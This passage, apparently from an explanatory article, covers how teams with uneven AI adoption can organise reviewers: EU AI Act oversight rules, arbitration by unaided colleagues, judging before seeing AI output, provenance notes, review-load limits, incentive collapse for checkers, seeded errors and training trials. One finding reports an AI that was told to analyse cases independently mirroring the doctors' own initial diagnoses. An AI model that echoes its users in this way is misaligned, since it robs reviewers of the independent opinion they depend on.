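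Jurors in these experiments never had to compare a radiologist who used AI with a colleague who didn't. A patient whose scan went to a non-user might argue that a colleague would have had an AI warning. If only one of a pair used AI, jurors might blame the user for ignoring the warning and excuse the non-user for never having seen it, or blame the hospital for letting the pair work that way. The experiments also did not cover a case like the consultant's, in which the person who signed did not know that a colleague had used AI.

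### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act regulates human oversight but does not directly address colleagues who differ in how much they use AI. Article 26 requires organisations that use a high-risk AI system to assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A junior doctor who notices a problem but cannot change the treatment might have the competence but not the authority. The article does not specify whether someone who reviews a colleague's AI-assisted work but does not use the system counts as an overseer. It also covers only high-risk systems, which may not include an AI scribe that only drafts notes.

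Article 14(5) comes closest to regulating a pair of checkers. It covers systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, for example by matching a face on camera against a database. An organisation may not act on a match unless the match has been "separately verified and confirmed by at least two natural persons" with the necessary competence, training and authority. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The article does not specify whether both people may rely on the same AI tool for their checks. If they do, they could tend to miss the same errors.

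These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

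Article 4 of the EU AI Act, on AI literacy, began to apply in February 2025. Its original wording requires organisations to ensure, "to their best extent", that staff who operate or use AI systems know enough about them. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage AI literacy training, so employers should check the amended Act for their current obligations.

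The original Article 4 requires organisations to take account of differences in staff's technical knowledge, experience, education and training. That could justify teaching the trainee and the consultant different things about the scribe. But a colleague who only reads the notes the scribe drafts may not count as dealing with its "operation and use".

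## How can a team with uneven adoption organise and train its reviewers?

A mixed team can have people who haven't seen the AI's answer settle disputes about it, and can require everyone to verify work to the same standard, however much they use AI. Researchers have tested parts of this approach, mostly on people making decisions alone. No study described here compared similar mixed teams organised in different ways by counting the errors they missed.

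| Measure | How far researchers have tested it |
|---|---|
| A second person, unaided by AI, settles disagreements between a colleague and the AI | Re-analysis of earlier experiments |
| Rotating pairs, or requiring a reviewer who knows the tool | Inferred only |
| Judging first and seeing the AI's output second | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Notes on what AI produced and what the author checked | Inferred only |
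| Limits on one reviewer's workload | Inferred only |
| Rewards for catching planted errors | Theory and simulation |
| Warnings attached to doubtful AI answers | One randomised trial |
| Training in the use of AI | Trials of trained doctors, without an untrained group |

### Who reviews whom

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for involving a non-user. It uses more than 41,000 judgements from ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting deepfakes, to compare two ways of working. In the usual one, a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. In the alternative, a person and the AI judge the case separately, and their answer stands if they agree. If they disagree, a second person decides without help from the AI.

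The alternative was more accurate in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points on average. People who received advice tended to stick to their own view. When they had first disagreed with the AI and the AI was right, they switched to its answer only 34% of the time, whereas the second person sided with the AI 71% of the time.

But the alternative did worse when the AI was wrong, by about 12 points. People who had been right at first resisted the AI's wrong advice 80% of the time, while a second person who had not seen the case before rejected it only 47% of the time. The AI was right in 77% of cases, so the gains when it was right outweighed these losses. On these figures, a mistake when the AI is wrong would have to be about three times as harmful as other mistakes to reverse the result.

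A non-user could be the second person, but that person's skill matters more than whether they use AI. When the second person was among the best third of unaided performers, the alternative beat AI advice by 5.6 to 17 points, depending on the first person's skill. When the second person was among the weakest third, it did slightly worse than AI advice. The alternative also needs a second person for 22% to 49% of cases, and nobody looks again when the first person and the AI agree on a wrong answer. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* makes a similar point about eye screening, where arbitration can correct the AI's errors only if the human readers don't share them.

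A simpler rule has non-users review users' work and users review non-users' work. In the earlier team of six, each non-user would then review 7.5 items a week instead of nine, and each heavy user 10 instead of seven. This moves some of the reviewing to the people whose work creates most of it. The rule fails in a team of five heavy users and one non-user, because the non-user would have to review all 75 of the heavy users' weekly items (15 each).

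Mixed pairs also need tools that work together. Otherwise, reviewers may set the AI tool aside. Eisemann and colleagues found that some German radiologists left the AI viewer to make conferences easier.

A reviewer who knows the tool should be better at catching its typical faults, such as omissions in scribe notes, but requiring one would exclude non-users from reviewing. A team could instead give non-users a short list of faults that its heavy users have found. Rotating reviewers might stop an author and reviewer from settling into too much trust or suspicion, although a new reviewer would know less about the author's work. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, consultant Leigh Coney suggests rotating reviews between teams and appointing a weekly "AI skeptic". These ideas are plausible but untested.

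A pairing is probably failing if the non-user almost never disagrees with the user, or if colleagues overrule the non-user without checking the source.

### When the reviewer sees the AI's output

People who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer seem more likely to reject its advice, whether that advice is right or wrong. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, asked people whether two photographs showed the same person. The AI was right 92.5% of the time. In one of three experiments, participants answered first and saw the AI's advice only when it contradicted their answer. They followed this advice less often than advice they saw from the start, so they resisted more wrong advice but also ignored more correct advice. Overall accuracy did not detectably change in any of the experiments.

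With such an accurate AI, rejecting even slightly more of its correct advice can cancel the benefit of judging first. Suppose that judging first leads people to reject an extra 10% of the wrong advice and an extra 2% of the correct advice, all of which they would otherwise have followed. In 1,000 cases, they would avoid 7.5 errors and make 18.5 new ones.

Participants who had to request the AI's match-or-mismatch answer followed it more often than those who saw it automatically. Light users who turn to AI only when they are unsure may also be more likely to follow its answers, though the experiment did not compare heavy and light users.

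A trial with doctors also found that neither order was clearly better. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 US doctors up to six written cases and a specially instructed version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85% on average. Those who wrote their own answers first averaged 75% before seeing the analysis and 82% after.

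The 3-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was designed to detect a difference of 10 points. But the doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI's analysis scored close to or above the doctors using it, so the trial mostly measured whether they accepted good advice. A trial with more wrong advice might favour the other order.

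The AI also copied the doctors, although it was instructed to analyse the case independently. When the doctors entered their answers first, its list included all three of their initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. A reviewer who wants an independent second opinion should therefore write down a judgement but not show it to the AI.

Reviewers who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer may also consult colleagues less. Fogliato, Wilson and Fisher (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to seek a colleague's opinion. A team that uses this order should therefore decide in advance which disagreements with the AI must go to a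 second person.

Neither order prevents people from counting the same evidence twice. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of radiologists who did no better on average with AI, even though the AI alone outperformed about three-quarters of them. They gave its predictions too little weight overall, but they also did not account for how often they and the AI were looking at the same information.

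When reviewers receive a finished draft, it isn't obvious what judgement they could make before reading it. One option is to first open the patient's record and list the medicines, allergies and unresolved problems that the note should mention. This should help them notice omissions, but no study described here tests it.

Making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer adds a modest amount of time. In Everett's trial, doctors who did this took about 92 seconds longer per case, after the researchers excluded six who had not followed the procedure. The practice has stopped working if first judgements become a formality, for example if reviewers leave them nearly blank, or if their answers begin to match the AI's so closely that they have probably looked at it early.

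### What travels with the work

An author who uses AI can attach a provenance note, a short statement of which parts AI produced and what the author checked against which source. The trainee in the earlier example could have written, "AI drafted the history and plan. I checked the allergies with the patient. I did not check the medicines." The consultant would then have known to ask about the blood thinner. A provenance note is more useful than a label that mentions only AI use. Such labels did not reliably improve reviewing in the experiments on disclosure.

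No trial described here tests such notes, and related evidence suggests they could also make reviewers too trusting. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 doctors answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with AI. Doctors who had been wrong accepted the AI's correct answers 77% of the time when it cited a supporting source, compared with 34% when it didn't. But doctors who had been right resisted its wrong answers only 35% of the time when it cited a supporting source, compared with 92% when it didn't.

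The researchers did not randomly assign supporting sources to answers, so the sources may not explain the whole difference. Wrong answers with apparent support may be harder to recognise anyway. Still, the words "checked against the record" could have a similar effect on a reviewer, especially if the author checked carelessly.

The form of an explanation can also affect how well reviewers judge AI output. HealthManagement's *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* describes an experiment in which radiologists did best when the AI showed its reasoning step by step. A list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors often use, made them more likely to follow incorrect suggestions. The equivalent for a colleague's work may be for the author to explain how they reached each important conclusion and link it to its source.

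Writing the note takes time, and an author who honestly discloses using AI could face a social penalty for it. If everyone attached a note, including people who worked by hand, AI users would stand out less and reviewers would also learn what non-users had checked. A team should worry if every note contains the same sentence, or if reviewers miss more errors in the parts that authors say they have checked.

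### How much work one reviewer may receive

Limits on review load are also untested, but there is indirect evidence for them. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), trained pathologists relied more on AI recommendations under time pressure, although automation bias did not become more frequent. More experienced pathologists seemed to rely on the AI less.

In the team of six, a limit that kept reviews at 30 minutes would leave 20 of the 50 weekly items waiting, unless the heavy users produced less or the team found 10 more hours for reviewing. If heavy users and non-users reviewed each other's work, each heavy user would spend five hours a week reviewing and each non-user 3.75. It seems fair that people whose AI use has saved them time should do the most reviewing.

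A team can also spend its limited review time on the items most likely to be wrong. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. The best policy in their study automated the confident cases and sent the uncertain ones to people, along with the AI's prediction. This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, and an AI scribe may leave out a medicine without flagging any uncertainty.

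The main drawback of a limit is delay, which could be dangerous in urgent care, so the limit needs an exception for urgent cases. If the limit is too high or people ignore it, the records should show reviews getting shorter whenever the queue gets longer.

### Why checking becomes harder to reward

Even reviewers with enough time may have little reason to check an AI that is nearly always right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. The pay needed to keep people checking rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. An employer might therefore prefer a less reliable AI, or rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures.

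A simple calculation shows the problem. Let $c$ be the cost of checking an item, $e$ the share of items with an error and $d$ the share of errors that a checker finds. A reviewer who cares only about the reward will check if the reward for each catch, $R$, satisfies

$$R \ge \frac{c}{e \times d}.$$

Suppose a check takes five minutes and finds 80% of errors. If 10% of items contain an error, the reviewer finds one in every 12.5 items on average, which takes about 63 minutes. If 1% contain an error, the reviewer finds one in every 125 items, which takes 625 minutes, or more than 10 hours. Checking is worthwhile only if catching an error is worth that much of the reviewer's time.

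If the employer can recognise and reward each catch, the average cost is still only the equivalent of five minutes per item, because the rewards are large but rarely paid. But an employer often sees only whether the finished work was correct. At a 1% error rate, a reviewer who never checks still delivers correct work 99% of the time, and checking raises this to 99.8%. To make that 0.8-point improvement worth five minutes of the reviewer's time, the employer would have to pay the equivalent of 625 minutes for every correct item.

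*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that the problem affects every payment scheme based only on accuracy, however complicated. The required payment grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

Real reviewers also check because they care about patients, customers or their reputation, so they need less incentive than the formula suggests. Checking is also not always worthwhile. If an average missed error does less harm than losing 625 minutes of work, a team with a 1% error rate would do better to spend its time elsewhere, just as a doctor may reasonably ignore an alert that is rarely useful.

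In a mixed team, this could skew attention towards non-users. If 1% of a heavy user's items and 5% of a non-user's contain errors, a reviewer finds five times as many errors per hour in the non-user's work. Favouring the non-user's work makes sense if all errors are equally serious, but not if the heavy user's rare errors are much more harmful.

Making checks quicker reduces the time spent per error caught. If a link to the right page of the record cuts a check from five minutes to one, a catch needs to be worth only 125 minutes to justify the checking at a 1% error rate. Making corrections easier may also help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when this took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably.

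Cachon also recommends learning which tasks the AI does well. Suppose that 1% of items contain an error, but all the errors are in a recognisable tenth of the items. If a reviewer checks only that tenth, 10% of the items checked contain an error, so finding each error again takes about 63 minutes instead of 625. Heavy users are probably the best source of this knowledge, if they have checked enough output to notice the pattern.

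### Planting errors to measure reviewers

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying reviewers a bonus for each one they find. If 5% of items contain a planted error and a check finds 80% of them, a bonus worth 125 minutes of a reviewer's time makes a five-minute check worthwhile, however rarely the AI makes a real mistake. The researchers tested the scheme only in simulations, which assumed how people would respond to payments.

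Airports already use seeded errors. In threat image projection, software adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag. If the screener flags it, a message explains that the threat was not real. If the screener misses it, a message says so and the system records the miss. Screeners therefore get practice and feedback on objects they would otherwise rarely see.

In laboratory searches, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, so adding fictional targets should help. Testing whether this makes screeners better at finding real bombs is much harder, because there are too few of them to measure the effect.

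In other fields, too, naturally occurring errors can be too rare to use for comparing reviewers. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) examined 5,264 AI-assisted readings. Pathologists became less accurate after seeing the AI's answer in 32 of them, and only 12 met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong answer. Dividing those 12 cases among four pairings would leave an average of three per pairing.

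A team could compare the four pairings of author and reviewer by planting errors in copies of finished work, assigning the copies to reviewers at random and recording which errors they miss. If it planted some errors in AI drafts before the authors saw them, it could also measure how many both the author and the reviewer miss. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real AI mistakes that someone has already corrected, since reviewers can't recognise these by their style. The planted errors should include omissions as well as false statements.

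Ten seeded errors per pairing would be far too few to compare pairings reliably. Suppose one pairing's true miss rate is 20% and another's is 40%. With ten errors each, the worse pairing would do at least as well as the better one about 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the team would need about 82 errors per pairing, or 328 for all four. Detecting a difference between 20% and 30% would take about 294 per pairing.

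Even these numbers are optimistic, because they hold only if the results are independent. One careless reviewer who handles 40 of the errors would make a whole pairing look bad.

A team of six that reviews 50 items a week and plants errors in one item out of 20 would need about two and a half years to collect 328 results. Ten similar teams could collect that many between them in about three months. A single team can still use a few planted errors for practice, but it should not rank colleagues by the results.

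Tracking one reviewer over time also takes many cases. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* planned for 180 chest X-rays per reader, spread over ten sessions, to detect a moderate change in how often a reader agreed with the AI. More agreement may indicate automation bias, or that the reader has learned when the AI is right.

Seeding errors takes time, and someone must remove every planted error before it reaches a patient or customer. Colleagues may also feel tricked unless they know that the programme exists. Coney suggests sharing anonymised results with the whole team. If reviewers catch nearly all the seeded errors while audits keep finding real ones they missed, they have probably learned to recognise the seeds.

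### What training trials can tell us

The main trials of AI-trained doctors show that they still follow bad advice, but don't show how much the training helped. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

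Doctors whose AI recommendations were error-free scored 84.9%, and those whose recommendations included some errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7), averaged over all six cases. If the faulty advice affected scores only on the three cases it concerned, it lowered those scores by about 28 points. Consulting the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician.

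Every doctor in the trial had taken the course, so the trial does not show whether untrained doctors would have done better, worse or equally badly. Two other studies have a similar limitation. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a randomised trial of AI access among 60 doctors, all of whom had been trained to use LLMs. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 185 medical students heard a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, then ranked possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Their accuracy rose with AI, but the study does not show whether the lecture contributed.

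A study of autism diagnosis seems to show that medical training protects people from wrong advice, but it doesn't cover training in AI. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 21 clinicians to assess written cases, some with software that suggested whether the child had autism. When the software was wrong, clinicians still in medical training made the right decision 0 out of 4 times, and those who had finished did so 4 out of 6 times. When the software was right, those still in training made the right decision 11 out of 16 times, and those who had finished did so 9 out of 16 times.

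Ten decisions are too few to establish the size of this difference. It is unclear whether the fully trained clinicians recognised bad advice or paid less attention to the software, since they did no better than the trainees when its advice was right. The study fits the earlier finding that clinical experience partly protects against bad advice, but it does not support any particular AI course.

The best evidence here on instruction is still the simulator experiment by Skitka and colleagues, in which explaining automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Reviewers may therefore need both warnings about false statements and practice in looking for omissions, for example by comparing a note with the record.

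A newer trial had more success with warnings on individual cases. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained doctors assessed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the doctors also saw the AI's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic-light colour and a rating from three AI models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

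The trial does not separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The warnings may also work less well on natural errors, because the three rating models might make the same errors as the AI they rate. A team should watch for reviewers who stop checking recommendations with a green light.

### Equal use or equal verification?

Training should probably aim to have everyone check AI output equally well. Teaching everyone to use AI equally would not guarantee that they check it, and the team would no longer have a colleague whose judgement is independent of the tool. It would also fail with people who object to AI on ethical grounds. Someone who wants the tool but whose phone can't run it should still get access, since giving everyone access doesn't require everyone to use it equally.

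Equal verification means an important claim gets the same check against its source whoever wrote it and whoever reviews it. Training for this would depend on how much each colleague uses AI. Non-users could practise on AI drafts with planted omissions, since they have had the least chance to learn the tool's faults. Heavy users could do some cases without AI, which Prasanna Tambe of Wharton suggests as a way to maintain skills. Light users, who may work both with and without AI on the same day, could do both exercises.

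No trial described here compares these two aims. Researchers could randomly assign mixed teams to a course on using AI or an equally long course on checking work, then count how many seeded errors each team misses. Some of those errors should be in work written without AI, because a course that made people suspicious only of AI might shift their attention away from their colleagues' ordinary mistakes.
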